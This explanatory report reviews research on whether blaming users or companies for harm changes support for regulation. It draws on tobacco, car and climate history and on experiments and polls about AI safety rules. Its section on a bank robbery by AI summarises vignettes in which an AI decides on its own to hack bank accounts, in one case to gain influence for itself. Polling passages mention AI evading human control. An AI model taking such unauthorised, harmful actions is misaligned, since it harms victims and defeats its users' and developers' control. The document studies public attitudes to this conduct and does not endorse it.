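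Congress passed the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act less than a year later. The law required the federal government to set safety standards for new vehicles and banned the sale of cars that did not meet them. Manufacturers had to certify that their cars complied and notify buyers of safety defects, but they did not have to repair those defects for free until Congress changed the law in 1974. The early standards covered seat belts, windscreens and steering columns that absorb the force of a crash.

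The effect that Nader and the researchers had on the law by changing the frame is hard to separate from other things that happened at about the same time. Annual road deaths had risen from about 36,000 in 1960 to about 47,000 in 1965. The 1964 election had given Democrats very large majorities in Congress. DeHaven's successors could show legislators specific parts that would save lives, so the proposed rules were practical. Then General Motors hired private detectives to investigate Nader, and in March 1966 its president had to apologise at a televised Senate hearing. The Senate later passed the bill by 76 votes to none, and may have been reacting to the scandal as much as to the argument about design.

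Congress treated regulating vehicles as compatible with holding drivers responsible. On the day President Lyndon Johnson signed the vehicle law, he signed another that pushed states to improve driver education and licensing.

In 1984 the Transportation Secretary, Elizabeth Dole, ordered manufacturers to phase in airbags or automatic belts, but promised to drop the requirement if states with two-thirds of the population made people wear seat belts. Car makers then paid for campaigns in favour of seat belt laws. Not enough states passed laws that met Dole's conditions, so Americans ended up with both seat belt laws and the requirement for manufacturers. This is the clearest case here of an industry promoting a rule for users to escape one for itself, though the seat belt laws also saved many lives.

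### Cigarettes

Tobacco companies at first mainly tried to create doubt about whether cigarettes were harmful, rather than blaming smokers. *Food industry messaging pulled from Big Tobacco playbook* (Mejia, 2014) describes two studies of the industry's public arguments by the Berkeley Media Studies Group (BMSG), a public health organisation. The first covered news, legislative testimony and industry documents from the 1950s and 1960s, and found hardly any appeals to personal responsibility, even after the Surgeon General's 1964 report on smoking.

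Mejia and colleagues later studied more than two decades of news coverage and found that the tobacco industry began using personal responsibility messages there in 1977. In the early 1970s, it had defended smoking as a freedom that regulation would violate. By the 1980s, when smokers and their families were suing, its main public argument was that smoking was an informed choice.

The late start makes sense, because a company that denies its product is dangerous can't easily say that customers accepted the danger. Daynard and Gottlieb point out in *Casting blame on the tobacco victim* that the companies eventually did both in court, denying that cigarettes had caused the illness while saying that every smoker knew the risk. If medical evidence defeated the denial, they could still argue that the smoker had chosen to take the risk.

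The fallback is legally known as assumption of risk. A defendant who uses it has to show that the injured person understood the danger, chose freely to face it and was willing to accept it. Traditionally, the defence blocked the claim completely. Most states later absorbed it into their rules for dividing fault, so a smoker who had known the risk might still recover some damages.

Blaming smokers worked very well for a long time. Levy (1997) wrote in *Tobacco Medicaid Litigation*, a paper for the libertarian Cato Institute, that no smoker had received a dollar in damages in 40 years. A Florida jury had awarded damages to a smoker named Carter in 1996, but the tobacco company was still appealing.

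The defence weakened from 1994 onwards, as lawyers obtained the companies' documents. A lawyer at the tobacco company Brown & Williamson had written in 1963 that the company was "in the business of selling nicotine, an addictive drug". A Philip Morris document from 1980 shows that the company's lawyers worried they couldn't defend smoking as a "free choice" if the smoker was addicted. Most smokers also started as teenagers, and many did not know how much danger they were in. Daynard and Gottlieb cite a survey of more than 3,000 adults in which only 40 percent of current smokers thought their risk of cancer was above average.

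Daynard and Gottlieb compare two tobacco trials from 1996. Carter's jury saw evidence that the company had concealed what it knew about addiction, and found for him despite struggling with the fact that he had chosen to smoke. The jury in *Rogers* did not see the same evidence and found for the company. The evidence of concealment may explain the different verdicts, but the cases differed in other ways, and Gottlieb worked for a project that promotes lawsuits against tobacco companies.

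By 1997, 39 states were suing to recover what their Medicaid programmes had spent on sick smokers. The companies' old defence, that the plaintiff had chosen to smoke, did not apply to a state. Levy objected that Florida had passed a law stripping the companies of their traditional legal rights simply because the state needed money and the industry had it. In 1998 the companies agreed to pay 46 states more than $200 billion over 25 years and to accept limits on their marketing. This resembles Iyengar's results, in that a trial about one smoker draws the jury's attention to what he should have done, while a suit over a state's medical bills is about smoking in general. But the states also had far more money for lawyers than any smoker did, and the companies' documents were public by then.

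Friedman, Cheyne and colleagues (2015), in *Tobacco industry use of personal responsibility rhetoric in public relations and litigation*, found that tobacco companies rarely used the phrase "personal responsibility" and preferred "freedom of choice". The companies used this phrase in court to mean that smokers had only themselves to blame, but in public relations they used it to mean liberty and the right to smoke, a more attractive message than blame.

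BMSG's *Personal responsibility rhetoric in tobacco- and obesity-related litigation, legislation and news coverage* describes this rhetoric as a key part of the industry's effort to delay, weaken and block regulation. That is a reasonable account of what the companies wanted, but it doesn't show that the rhetoric worked, since lobbying and campaign donations could have blocked the same bills.

Some evidence also suggests that smokers can blame themselves without opposing regulation of the industry. In the focus groups described in *Older smokers could be the strongest supporters for U.S. government regulation*, one man said, "I can't blame the tobacco companies; it is still me." Others answered that nobody could choose responsibly without knowing that cigarettes were addictive. The study nonetheless identifies older smokers as potentially the strongest supporters of tobacco regulation. Focus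 groups are too small to show how common it is for smokers to both blame themselves and support regulation.

The argument from choice was also weak because smoke reaches people who aren't smoking. A waitress in a smoky restaurant had not chosen to smoke, so "freedom of choice" gave her as much reason to support a smoking ban as to oppose one.

### Climate change and the mild alternative

Oil companies have a better case for holding consumers responsible than tobacco companies did, since customers buy petrol to burn it. In 2021, Geoffrey Supran and Naomi Oreskes published a computer-assisted analysis of 180 ExxonMobil documents, including scientific papers, internal memos and paid opinion pieces in the *New York Times*. They found that the company's public material relied on talk of "risk" and of consumers' "demand" for energy, which presented fossil fuels as something the public required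 and the company merely supplied. They compared this to the way the tobacco industry shifted responsibility onto its customers.

ExxonMobil dismissed the research as part of a litigation strategy. The word counts don't depend on anyone's motives, but their interpretation is more open to argument because an energy company has ordinary reasons to write about demand.

Other industries had used the approach earlier. Chater and Loewenstein's *The Long Push To Blame Systemic Problems On Individuals* begins with a famous 1971 American television advertisement in which an actor dressed as a Native American paddles through floating rubbish. Its slogan was "People start pollution. People can stop it." The sponsor, Keep America Beautiful, had backing from drinks and packaging companies, which were making more and more of the containers people threw away.

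The behavioural scientists Nick Chater and George Loewenstein once thought small changes to individual behaviour could solve large problems cheaply. In *The i-frame and the s-frame* (2023), they say this was a mistake. "I-frame" measures aim to help individuals behave better within the existing system, for example by showing households how their electricity use compares with their neighbours'. "S-frame" measures change the rules, taxes and institutions that make up the system. For smoking, a gruesome picture on the packet is an i-frame measure and a tobacco tax is an s-frame measure.

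They argue that i-frame measures have little effect, citing an analysis of 126 trials by two American government "nudge units". The trials covered 23 million people and had an average effect of 1.4 percentage points, compared with 8.7 in trials published in academic journals, mostly because journals prefer to publish successes. They worry more that attention to individuals reduces support for stronger policies. They think people tend to treat responsibility as a fixed amount, so that assigning more to consumers leaves less for everyone else, and that anyone who has taken one step against a danger feels less need for another. Corporations that oppose regulation have therefore been happy to pay for advice to consumers.

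The most direct evidence comes from six experiments that Loewenstein ran with David Hagmann and Emily Ho. Participants imagined they were policymakers deciding on a carbon tax of $40 a ton. Some could also choose a nudge, which would sign households up for renewable electricity unless they opted out. In the later experiments, participants considered both policies, but the order varied.

| Experiment | People compared | Supported the tax when it came alone or first | Supported the tax when the nudge was available or came first |
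|---|---|---|---|
| 1A | 201 | 70% | 55% |
| 1B, tax described mildly | 401 | 72% | 63% |
| 1B, tax described as costly | 399 | 46% | 38% |
| 2 | 402 | 45% | 26% |
| 3A | 409 | 61% | 43% |
| 3B, public policy graduates | 321 | 76% | 59% |
| 4 | 379 | 70% | 60% |

Support for the carbon tax was lower with the nudge in all seven comparisons, by about 0.3 standard deviations on average, and four of the differences were statistically significant. A nudge about pensions made no difference to support for the tax, so people were not simply reluctant to choose two policies. Considering the tax first did not reduce support for the nudge.

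Some of the drop may come from the choices on offer. Someone who could choose only the tax or nothing might pick the tax despite disliking it, then switch to a painless alternative when one is offered, without changing her opinion of the tax. The drop would matter just as much in a real legislature, where opponents of a strong bill often propose a weak one.

The nudge also didn't blame anybody. Hagmann, Ho and Loewenstein think it reduced support for the tax by giving people false hope of a cheap solution. In the last experiment, telling people that the nudge would have only a small effect raised support for the tax from 60 to 72 percent, and telling them the tax could pay for cuts in other taxes raised it to 73 percent. The nudge itself stayed popular. Advocates of strong rules can apparently accept a mild measure as long as they are honest about how small its effect is.

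In experiment 1B, a description that emphasised higher prices for transport and heating reduced support for the tax by 26 points, about three times as much as the nudge did.

*Costly Distractions* (Hagmann, Liao and colleagues, 2023) came closer to testing blame. In two preregistered experiments with 1,800 people, covering climate change, retirement savings and public health, some participants learned about policies aimed at individuals, such as awareness campaigns, and others learned about taxes and mandates. The first group was more likely to suggest policies aimed at individuals themselves, to hold individuals rather than organisations responsible, and to donate to a charity that educates individuals rather than one that seeks systemic reform. These results link a focus on individuals to both blame and behaviour, although choosing between two charities is not quite the same as opposing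 a law.

### People who recycle and still want a carbon tax

In an experiment in Japan published in 2017, Seth Werfel asked some households to tick off the steps they had taken to save energy. These households were less supportive of a carbon tax than those that had not filled in the list, and the people who ticked the most boxes were especially unsupportive. According to Scientific American's *Small Steps to Save Energy Exhaust Political Will for Bigger Actions*, asking about a single easy action such as recycling also lowered support overall, but the drop was not statistically significant.

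In *Moderating spillover*, Sparkman, Attari and Weber (2021) tested when this happens. Their first experiment had 3,182 usable responses from Americans. Some participants ticked off energy-saving habits, some also wrote about how those habits reflected their values, and the rest did neither. Everyone then rated a state carbon tax of $50 a ton. Some were told that the tax would cost the average consumer about $60 a month, and others that polluting industries would have to pay.

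The checklist lowered support for the version that charged consumers, but only by about a sixth of a standard deviation. It had no detectable effect when industry paid, or when people had also written about their values. People who had ticked boxes were more likely to say that the consumer tax, an extra $60 a month, was unfair because they already did a lot.

Among people who had done neither task, support was almost a full standard deviation higher when industry paid the tax, a difference about six times the size of the checklist effect. The two versions of the tax differed in more than framing, since only one gave a monthly price. The result still suggests that a company fighting a rule would gain more by convincing people that they will pay for it than by reminding them of their own duties.

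The second experiment tested only the consumer version of the tax, with 1,599 people. In the control group, 49.8 percent supported it, compared with 45 percent of people who filled in the checklist, a difference that was not statistically significant. Among those who also connected their habits to their values and identity, support was 57 percent. Sparkman and colleagues combined the two experiments and estimated that the checklist alone reduced support by about 0.12 standard deviations. They concluded that attention to personal behaviour rarely hurts support for climate policy and can increase it. Their samples were younger and more liberal than the country's population, and the writing task was rather elaborate, since companies that advertise about carbon footprints do not usually ask readers to write about their identity.

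People in these experiments also thought responsibility could be shared. More than 85 percent said both lifestyle changes and policy changes were necessary. Agreement that industry should do its part averaged about 6 out of 7 in every group, whether or not people had just thought about their own habits.

Reminding people of their past behaviour may have opposing effects. Karine Lacroix and colleagues ran three surveys of American adults, the largest with 2,461 people. The reminders made people feel both that they had already done enough and that they were the kind of person who cares about the environment, according to the Institute for Public Relations' *Does personal climate change mitigation behavior influence collective behavior*. The first feeling is a reason to oppose a new policy and the second a reason to support it, so the two could easily cancel out.

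The most recent challenge to Chater and Loewenstein is *Exposure to individual climate solutions does not reduce support for systemic solutions*, by Ghasemi, Almasi and colleagues (2025). They showed ten climate policies to 303 Iranians and 308 Australian students. Some people saw mostly policies aimed at individuals, and others saw mostly policies aimed at the system. In a second experiment, with 624 members of the Australian public, some people saw only individual measures, some saw only systemic ones and the rest took a science quiz. Neither experiment found a significant effect on support for government policy or on beliefs about the government's responsibility.

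This is decent evidence against a large effect, but not against a small one. With roughly 200 people in each group, the second experiment had about an 85 percent chance of detecting a difference as large as the average in Loewenstein's experiments, but only about a 25 percent chance of detecting one the size of the checklist effect. Ghasemi and colleagues also asked people to rate policies rather than choose between them, and someone who rates both a tax and a nudge highly may still choose the nudge.

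### When blaming users weakens support

These results fit together better if we separate blaming people from offering them an easier option. Support for a tax fell most when people could choose a mild measure instead, the measure addressed the same problem, and they thought it would work. Merely seeing individual measures, or thinking about their own habits, had little or no effect. An industry that wants to avoid a rule would therefore probably do better to sponsor a training course or a voluntary programme than to publicly blame its customers. Car makers took a similar approach when they supported seat belt laws.

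Who pays for a rule also seems to matter a great deal. People who feel they have already done their part resent having to pay, but they don't seem to mind when a manufacturer pays. Most AI safety requirements would make the developer pay, so opponents would have to persuade people that the cost will reach them through higher prices or worse products.

Blaming users works better in court, where a jury has to decide whether one person deserves money, than the opinion studies would suggest. Even there, it depends on whether the user knew the danger and chose it freely. The tobacco companies' argument weakened when their own files showed what they had concealed, and they could never convincingly blame children or people who breathed someone else's smoke.

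None of the climate experiments tested how a company blaming its customers affects support for regulating that company. The closest, *Costly Distractions*, measured whom people blamed, what they proposed and where they donated. Blaming users could plausibly reduce support for rules on manufacturers, but the size of that effect remains unknown, despite the tobacco industry's confidence in the argument.

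## Whom people blame when AI does harm, and whether it changes support for rules

Many people already seem to blame users when AI does harm, so opponents of rules for AI companies may not have to persuade them to. The FrameWorks Institute, a non-profit think tank, describes a way of thinking it calls "bad actors, not rigged systems" in its guide for campaigners, *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026). People who think this way see AI as an objective tool that exists to make life easier. When it does harm, they assume something unusual has gone wrong and blame whoever was using it, rather than the technology or the company that built it. To them, the natural remedy is to stop the bad actor, so they tend to underrate the need to regulate the industry.

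### The bad-actor mindset

FrameWorks calls this a cultural mindset, a deep assumption that people reason from without noticing. A poll might find that most people want outside audits of AI companies. Research on mindsets tries to explain how those people would reason about an audit law and which arguments would make sense to them. FrameWorks based much of this research on interviews and group discussions, building on earlier interviews described in a 2021 brief, before ChatGPT existed.

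Such research is good at finding patterns that a questionnaire would miss. Seismic's focus groups found a similar pattern among workers who thought retraining was their own duty. But this research is not experimental, so it doesn't show that blaming users causes people to oppose regulation. People who already dislike regulation may prefer explanations that involve a few bad people. FrameWorks also says that everyone holds several mindsets, some of them competing, so the same person might blame a fraudster in one conversation and a technology company in the next.

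People can also blame the machine. FrameWorks found that people often think of AI as separate from humans and overlook the staff who choose its data, design it and check its results. It recommends correcting this by describing the people involved at every stage. In its surveys, two messages that did so reduced agreement with the idea that AI doesn't need humans by about 4 and 6 percent compared with a control group. One of these results met only FrameWorks's looser 10 percent threshold for significance.

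FrameWorks also advises campaigners to say that AI isn't conscious. This seemed to reassure some participants who had argued that AI might one day take over. FrameWorks considers that a success because it wants people to think about bias and injustice instead, but anyone worried about losing control of AI would see it as a failure. The message might remind people that companies are responsible for what they build, but it might also remove one of the main reasons for strict rules. The reassurance is also less convincing after the break-ins of 2026, since a system doesn't need to be conscious to do something its makers never intended.

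### Messages about responsibility, without the policy results

The FrameWorks Institute came close to testing whether messages about responsibility change support for rules. Its methods supplement, published in May 2026, describes three waves of online experiments with 7,867 American adults. Participants either read a short message, which stayed on the screen for at least 30 seconds, or went straight to the questions.

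The supplement dates these surveys to between July 2022 and March 2023, but it also describes refining the survey messages after group discussions in August 2023, so at least one of the dates must be wrong. The timing matters a little because public awareness of AI grew quickly after ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

Three of the messages are especially relevant:

- **Collective responsibility:** society has a duty to make sure AI benefits the public, is failing in it, and should demand regulation.
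- **Government responsibility:** the government has that duty, is failing in it, and must regulate.
- **A system rigged by corporations:** big companies control AI and put profits ahead of the public, so people should hold them accountable and regulate the use of data.

The researchers then measured support for policies, some of which are close to safety requirements. In the second wave, these included letting citizens sue companies whose AI products cause harm, requiring developers to publish two independent audits of their training data, and requiring companies to investigate and fix problems with their products. The third wave presumably asked about the same policies, since the supplement lists only the questions that changed between waves.

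However, the supplement's four graphs cover what people understood about bias and human involvement in AI, not their support for policy, and they leave out the three messages above. The closest published result is for a message that AI "echoes" the biases in its data. One version added that powerful people have most of the control. Compared with the control group, agreement that biased generative AI causes harm rose by 6.5 percent with this version and by 1.75 percent with the version that did not mention power. This suggests that naming the powerful may help people see the harm, but the published results do not compare the two versions directly.

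The missing results are weak evidence that the responsibility messages had no large effect on support for regulation, and almost no evidence about whether they had a small one. FrameWorks advises campaigners, so it would have had good reason to publish a large increase. But it chose the graphs to support particular recommendations, most of which are about understanding AI, so it may have left out results for a message that raised support for audits without improving anyone's understanding of bias.

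The experiments would probably have missed a small effect. The second wave divided 2,931 people among 12 messages and a control group, or about 225 per group if the groups were equal. Groups of that size give an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of about 0.26 standard deviations, but less than a 20 percent chance of detecting a difference of 0.1 standard deviations, which is roughly the effect Brodeur and colleagues found for bad news about AI's electricity use.

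Even full results would not answer the question about blame, because all three messages also call for regulation. If people who read about corporations became more supportive of audits, they might have been responding to the blame or to the call for regulation. The messages about society and government are worded almost identically, which makes them a fairly clean comparison. But both are about who should solve the problem, not who caused it, and neither blames the user. Still, FrameWorks presumably has people's answers to the policy questions, and publishing them would cost much less than running a new survey.

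FrameWorks recommends talking about corporate power, mainly based on interviews. It reports that after reading about power, people thought of remedies such as better regulation of the industry. It tested these messages in interviews with 50 people in August 2024. One version asked readers to "hold corporations accountable for their AI technologies", so the wording itself may have prompted some of them to suggest doing so.

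### A bank robbery by AI

In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) asked people to divide blame for a specific harm. In their first story, a man asks a popular AI system to "generate money quickly". The system decides on its own to hack into hundreds of accounts at a bank, and the bank and its customers lose millions of dollars.

Fifty people from Britain and the United States, recruited through Prolific, rated Henry and the AI on separate scales from 0 to 100. On average, they rated the AI's blame at 78 and Henry's at 45. They also thought the AI had done more to cause the losses and was better able to foresee them. In explaining their answers, they most often mentioned intention or foresight (26 percent of responses), followed by the AI's autonomy (20 percent).

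Four more experiments changed who did what, with roughly 50 to 80 people reading each story. These were the average blame ratings:

| What happened | User | AI | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| User orders the hack | 87 | 47 | not mentioned |
| User asks for money, AI decides to hack | 50 | 74 | not mentioned |
| AI chooses its own goal and decides to hack | 49 | 73 | not mentioned |
| AI orders the hack, man carries it out | 87 | 57 | not mentioned |
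| AI asks for money, man decides to hack | 94 | 26 | not mentioned |
| User orders the hack, developer had ignored its own test results | 88 | 49 | 78 |
| User asks for money, AI decides to hack, developer had not tested enough | 36 | 68 | 82 |

These ratings don't fit a simple tendency to blame users, since people blamed Henry heavily when he ordered the crime and much less when he didn't. FrameWorks's findings could still be right, because Carro and Lagnado told participants exactly what each party had done. In ordinary life people often hear only that someone used AI and something went wrong, and the bad-actor mindset may describe how they fill in the rest.

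In the third row's story, Henry only tells the AI that he has political ideas and hopes to raise money for a campaign. The AI then concludes that money would increase its own influence, and robs the bank. Oddly, Henry's average rating was still 49, almost the same as when he had asked the AI to make money. Perhaps people wanted to blame a human and he was the only one in the story. Ratings also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 35 points, so many people must have rated him far above or below 49.

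People also judged a human more harshly than an AI for the same decision. The AI got 74 when it chose to hack the bank after a vague instruction, while Henry got 94 for the same choice after the same instruction. The version in which Henry made the choice may have seemed far-fetched, since the AI wanted the money for its own political campaign. But if the difference is real, people may assign more blame when a news report names an executive who approved a release than when it mentions only the company's AI.

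### When the story includes a developer

Adding a developer made a large difference. When the AI had chosen to hack the bank by itself, people blamed the developer most, at 82, and Henry much less, at 36. They did so even though, in this version, the developer expected users to watch the AI continuously and Henry had left it unsupervised while he went grocery shopping. A company that blames a careless user for what its agent did may therefore fail to convince the public.

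When Henry had ordered the hack, people still blamed him most, but the developer was only 10 points behind. They even rated the developer as better able than Henry to foresee the harm, 81 to 71. Justice Traynor gave a similar reason for making manufacturers pay for exploding bottles. The story also resembles the Raine family's allegations against OpenAI.

In the misuse story, blaming the developer did not reduce the blame assigned to Henry, the user. His rating was 87 when the story mentioned no developer and 88 when it did, even though the developer was rated 78. This is evidence against Chater and Loewenstein's suggestion that assigning more responsibility to one party leaves less for others. Their suggestion may hold when the user meant no harm, since Henry's rating in that story fell from 50 to 36 when a developer was included.

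There are two reasons to be careful about this drop. First, Carro and Lagnado compared people from separate experiments rather than assigning them at random to the two versions, and the first group was younger, averaging 38 years old compared with 46. Second, in their last experiment, Henry's blame fell even further, to 28, when the story left out the developer but described the AI as a language model plus a tool that acts on its instructions. Adding any party, human or not, may be enough to draw attention away from the user.

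The larger problem for arguments about developer responsibility is that the developer behaved badly in both stories. In one, the developer found during testing that its system could suggest ways to attack banks, but released it anyway to get ahead of competitors. In the other, the developer's tests fell short of accepted technical standards. No version included a developer whose AI did harm despite proper testing, so the ratings don't show how much of the blame was for building the AI and how much was for negligence. A supporter of user responsibility could accept all these results and still say that careful developers should be left alone.

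People blamed the developer about equally for ignoring its test results and for not testing enough. A law that requires only testing would deal with too little testing, but it might not stop a company from running the test, seeing the danger and releasing the model anyway. People who dislike both failures might support a power to stop releases, which California and New York removed from their bills. But Carro and Lagnado didn't ask people about any law. Someone who rates the developer's blame at 82 out of 100 might want a testing requirement, or might think, like David Sacks, that lawsuits are enough.

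### Does human-like language protect the company?

Critics of describing AI in human terms worry that it misleads people about what the systems are. If a newspaper writes that an AI "decided" to do something, readers might also blame the AI instead of the company. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* tested whether wording affects whom people hold responsible, with 815 Americans who had no background in computer science.

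Before and after reading, participants considered six short cases of harm and ranked the user, the "developer or deployer" and the AI system from most to least responsible. In one case, a restaurant's chatbot gives a customer wrong allergy information, and the customer has a life-threatening reaction. In another, someone deliberately uses AI to run a misinformation campaign. On a scale where 1 is most responsible, the average rank was about 1.8 for users, 2.0 for developers or deployers and 2.2 for the AI.

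Users ranked first, as the bad-actor mindset would suggest, but the choice of cases probably explains part of this. In most of them, a person trusted an AI's answer without checking it or set out to deceive others. None involved an agent that committed a crime on its own initiative. The ranking also allowed no ties, whereas Carro and Lagnado's participants could blame everyone fully. Because the question combined developers with deployers, the results don't show whether people would hold OpenAI or the restaurant responsible for the allergy advice.

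Wording made no detectable difference to the rankings. The researchers used a Bayes factor, which compares how well two hypotheses predict the results:

$$BF_{01} = \frac{p(\text{data} \mid \text{no effect})}{p(\text{data} \mid \text{some effect})}$$

With the packets about language models and recommendation systems combined, the Bayes factor in favor of no effect was 6.7 for users, 6.4 for developers or deployers and 7.3 for the AI. Someone who had thought an effect and no effect equally likely beforehand would, with a factor of 6.7, be about 87 percent confident that there was none. The factor depends on the effect size the researchers expected, which was typically around a quarter of a position or less. The test provides little evidence about much smaller effects.

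The study also did not test whether human-like language in the description of a harmful incident changes whom readers blame, which is probably the situation critics have in mind. The human-like language appeared in general articles about how AI works, and everyone then read the same descriptions of the harmful cases. A headline such as "AI robs bank" might still make readers less likely to blame the developer than "Company's software robs bank" would.

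The result for the fifth packet, about catastrophic risks, is more informative about safety rules. The 97 people who read it came to see AI's effect on society less favourably, by 0.4 points on a five-point scale, but the evidence favoured little or no change in how they ranked users and developers, and was inconclusive for the AI. Making people more worried about AI apparently did not make them hold its developers more responsible for everyday harms. The comparison is less exact because the cases before and after reading were different, but the result fits the distinction between how dangerous people think AI is and whom they blame for harm.

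The packet also reduced confidence that testing can make AI safe, by about 0.3 points. Campaigners might not want this effect. A person who no longer trusts testing could ask for something stronger, such as a pause, but could also see little point in a law that requires tests.

### Who should write the rules

Carro and Lagnado measured blame without asking about laws. In Lundgren and Tallberg's conjoint experiment of December 2025, people chose between rules that government authorities would develop and rules that technology firms would develop, but they did not read about a culprit.

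On average, people preferred government to the firms by only about 3 percentage points, a quarter of the margin by which they preferred safety to innovation. People in China, Germany, Britain and the United States preferred government, people in Brazil slightly preferred the firms, and people in India and South Africa had no clear preference. Safety was preferred to innovation in all seven countries, although the result for China was not statistically significant.

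Preferences also depended on how AI was used. People preferred government rules for AI in policing and warfare, but had no clear preference about who should write the rules for AI at work. Lundgren and Tallberg suggest this is because firms are the main operators in the workplace. If so, people may judge who should write a rule partly by who knows the work, rather than by whom they distrust.

Even the small preference for government depended on the order of the questions. Each person considered workplaces, policing and warfare in random order. Compared with the first set of questions, the preference for government was 4 points stronger in the second and about 3 points stronger in the third. If the overall gap was about 3 points, the preference in the first set was only around 1 point. The preference for safety did not change significantly with the order.

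A campaigner could reasonably conclude that "safety first" is a better slogan than "don't let companies regulate themselves", but it would be harder to conclude anything about blame. Someone who blames developers for harm might want government to write the rules because the companies have proved untrustworthy, or might want the companies to fix the harm themselves. In the overall survey, people who trusted technology firms were not significantly less supportive of regulating AI than people who distrusted them.

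The choice between government and firms is also too simple to cover laws like California's SB 53, which gives both a role. A respondent who wanted companies to develop the rules and the state to enforce them could not choose that answer.

### Changing only the blame

None of these studies isolates the effect of blame on support for safety requirements. FrameWorks changed the culprit and the remedy at the same time. Carro and Lagnado changed the culprit's conduct but didn't ask about laws, while Lundgren and Tallberg asked about rules but didn't vary who was to blame. Polls can include a response option that holds users responsible, as the AI Policy Institute's have, but they measure opinions about responsibility without trying to change them.

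A better experiment would keep the facts of an incident the same and change only the verdict. For example, three groups could read about an accountant whose AI agent breaks into a rival firm's files. All three would read that the accountant ignored an on-screen warning and that the developer skipped a test that would have caught the problem. One group would then read that an official inquiry found the accountant mainly at fault, another that it found the developer mainly at fault, and the third that it reached no conclusion. A control group would read nothing about AI.

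Keeping both mistakes in every version is important because if only the developer's version mentioned the skipped test, its readers would also learn that testing could have prevented the break-in. That would give them a good reason to support a testing law, whomever they blame.

Participants would then say whether they support mandatory testing, incident reporting, a government power to stop releases, and heavier penalties for careless users. The questions about blame should come afterwards, so they don't prompt people to connect blame with their support for these laws. Half of the participants could rate each law separately, and the other half could choose only one. The crowding-out experiments on climate policy suggest that a milder alternative matters most when people have to choose.

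Studies should also vary the severity of the harm. People might be content to fine an accountant over stolen files but want duties imposed on the developer if the same AI agent shut down a hospital.

Researchers could also estimate how much support a change in blame produces:

$$\text{support gained per point of blame} = \frac{\text{difference in support}}{\text{difference in blame}}$$

If the verdict against the developer raised the developer's blame rating by 30 points and support for mandatory testing by 3 percentage points, each extra point of blame would raise support by a tenth of a percentage point. This calculation assumes that the verdict affects support only by changing blame. The verdict might also make people more afraid of AI, for example, so the survey should measure fear too.

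The verdict might also have no effect on how people assign blame, because people who know the facts may make up their own minds. That would suggest campaigners should spend less effort arguing about responsibility and more finding out what the developer knew before the release. If blame did change but support for testing didn't, the more likely explanation would be that people see punishing a company and regulating an industry as separate questions.

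## How trade-offs and question wording change the measured majority

Support for AI safety requirements ranged from 59 to 89 percent in American polls published in the summer of 2026. Those two figures come from polls about a month apart, so a change in public opinion is unlikely to explain the gap. The pollsters asked about different requirements, and some included an objection or an alternative in the question.

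### Eight questions about oversight

The AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for AI regulation but describes its research as independent, surveyed 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June 2026. It recruited them from opt-in online panels and weighted the answers by gender, race, education, age and 2024 vote. The reported margin of error of 4.2 points covers chance but not any differences between people who volunteer for surveys and other voters. YouGov got similar results when it repeated some of the institute's questions in 2023.

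The institute's report, *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), gives the results of eight questions about federal oversight:

| What people could choose | For oversight | For the alternative, or opposed |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory standards, or no regulation | 78% | 8% |
| A focus on safety review, or on AI opportunity | 69% | 19% |
| A formal review like the one for new drugs, or light-touch oversight | 68% | 20% |
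| Required review, or voluntary review | 65% | 22% |
| Government-led standards, or company-led standards | 62% | 24% |
| Support or oppose a bill requiring safety tests before release | 71% | 13% |
| Support or oppose a formal safety review before release | 65% | 19% |
| Support or oppose government testing for national security risks | 59% | 23% |

Oversight had more support than the alternative in every question, by at least five to two. The institute concludes that support persists across framings, and the direction of the results is consistent with that. But the questions differed in the policies they described as well as in their wording, so the 19-point range does not measure the effect of framing alone.

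The bill that would make companies test their models got 71 percent support, while the question about letting government experts test them got 59 percent. Both questions included critics' warnings about government power and slower development, so those warnings probably don't explain the gap. Democrats and Republicans supported the bill equally, at 72 percent, but only 56 percent of Democrats and 65 percent of Republicans supported testing by government experts. With Donald Trump in office, some Democrats may not have wanted his officials to have more influence over technology companies. This is a guess, but if it is right, those Democrats were reacting to who runs the government rather than to testing.

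The institute says that for several topics it used split samples, in which different people see different versions of a question. However, its *AI Toplines* (2026), which give the full wording, mark just two questions as asked of only some respondents, and neither is about oversight. If everyone answered all eight oversight questions, their earlier answers could have affected their later ones, because people like to be consistent.

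The institute got even higher figures by asking people to agree or disagree with a statement. For example, 86 percent agreed that the most powerful AI systems should have a guaranteed "off switch". The statement included no reason to disagree, and survey respondents tend to agree with statements. Another statement combined two claims, that there is a serious risk of losing control of AI and that Congress should ensure someone addresses it. Some of the 84 percent who agreed may have accepted only one of the claims.

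### "Guardrails" or "no regulation"

The largest majority for oversight, 78 percent to 8, came from a choice between two very different packages. The "regulatory guardrails" option would require companies to take safety and security measures, including "preventing AI from being used to create bioweapons and from evading human control". The "no regulation" option would give companies no new duties, and "all responsibility for illegal activity would fall on users".

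Respondents might have chosen guardrails because of the bioweapons, because leaving everything to users seemed wrong, or because "no regulation" sounds reckless. The result can't separate these reasons. It also doesn't show that people prefer developer responsibility to user responsibility by almost ten to one, since the guardrails option would still let courts punish users.

The institute writes that its central questions presented regulation alongside the counterargument. Several did, but this one doesn't mention cost, delay or China. Someone who wants to regulate how AI is used would also describe the alternative differently. Matt Perault of Andreessen Horowitz might offer "enforce existing laws against fraud and discrimination, and give prosecutors more money to do it", which would probably attract more than 8 percent of respondents.

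A better test would use four versions of the question: one with the words about bioweapons and control, one with the words about users, one with both, and one with neither. If researchers randomly assigned 1,000 people to the four versions, about 500 would see each phrase and 500 would not, so they could measure both effects with the same sample.

The institute also offered a temporary ban on building AI systems more powerful than today's, until research showed that they would be safe. Voters preferred the ban to no regulation by 63 percent to 17, but preferred guardrails to the ban by 66 percent to 21. A campaigner for a ban could therefore use this poll to report that nearly two-thirds of voters chose one, and an opponent could use it to report that only a fifth did.

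### The ban that lost 19 points

Support for banning data centres also depended on the alternative offered. When the alternative was a local data centre with no AI-specific rules, 57 percent chose to ban new data centres from their community. Only 38 percent chose the identically worded ban when the alternative was a data centre with AI guardrails.

As with the carbon tax and the nudge, people can switch options without changing their preferences. A voter who prefers a data centre with safeguards to none, and none to an unregulated one, chooses the ban in the first question and rejects it in the second. If everyone's preferences stayed the same, roughly a fifth of the sample must have ranked the options this way.

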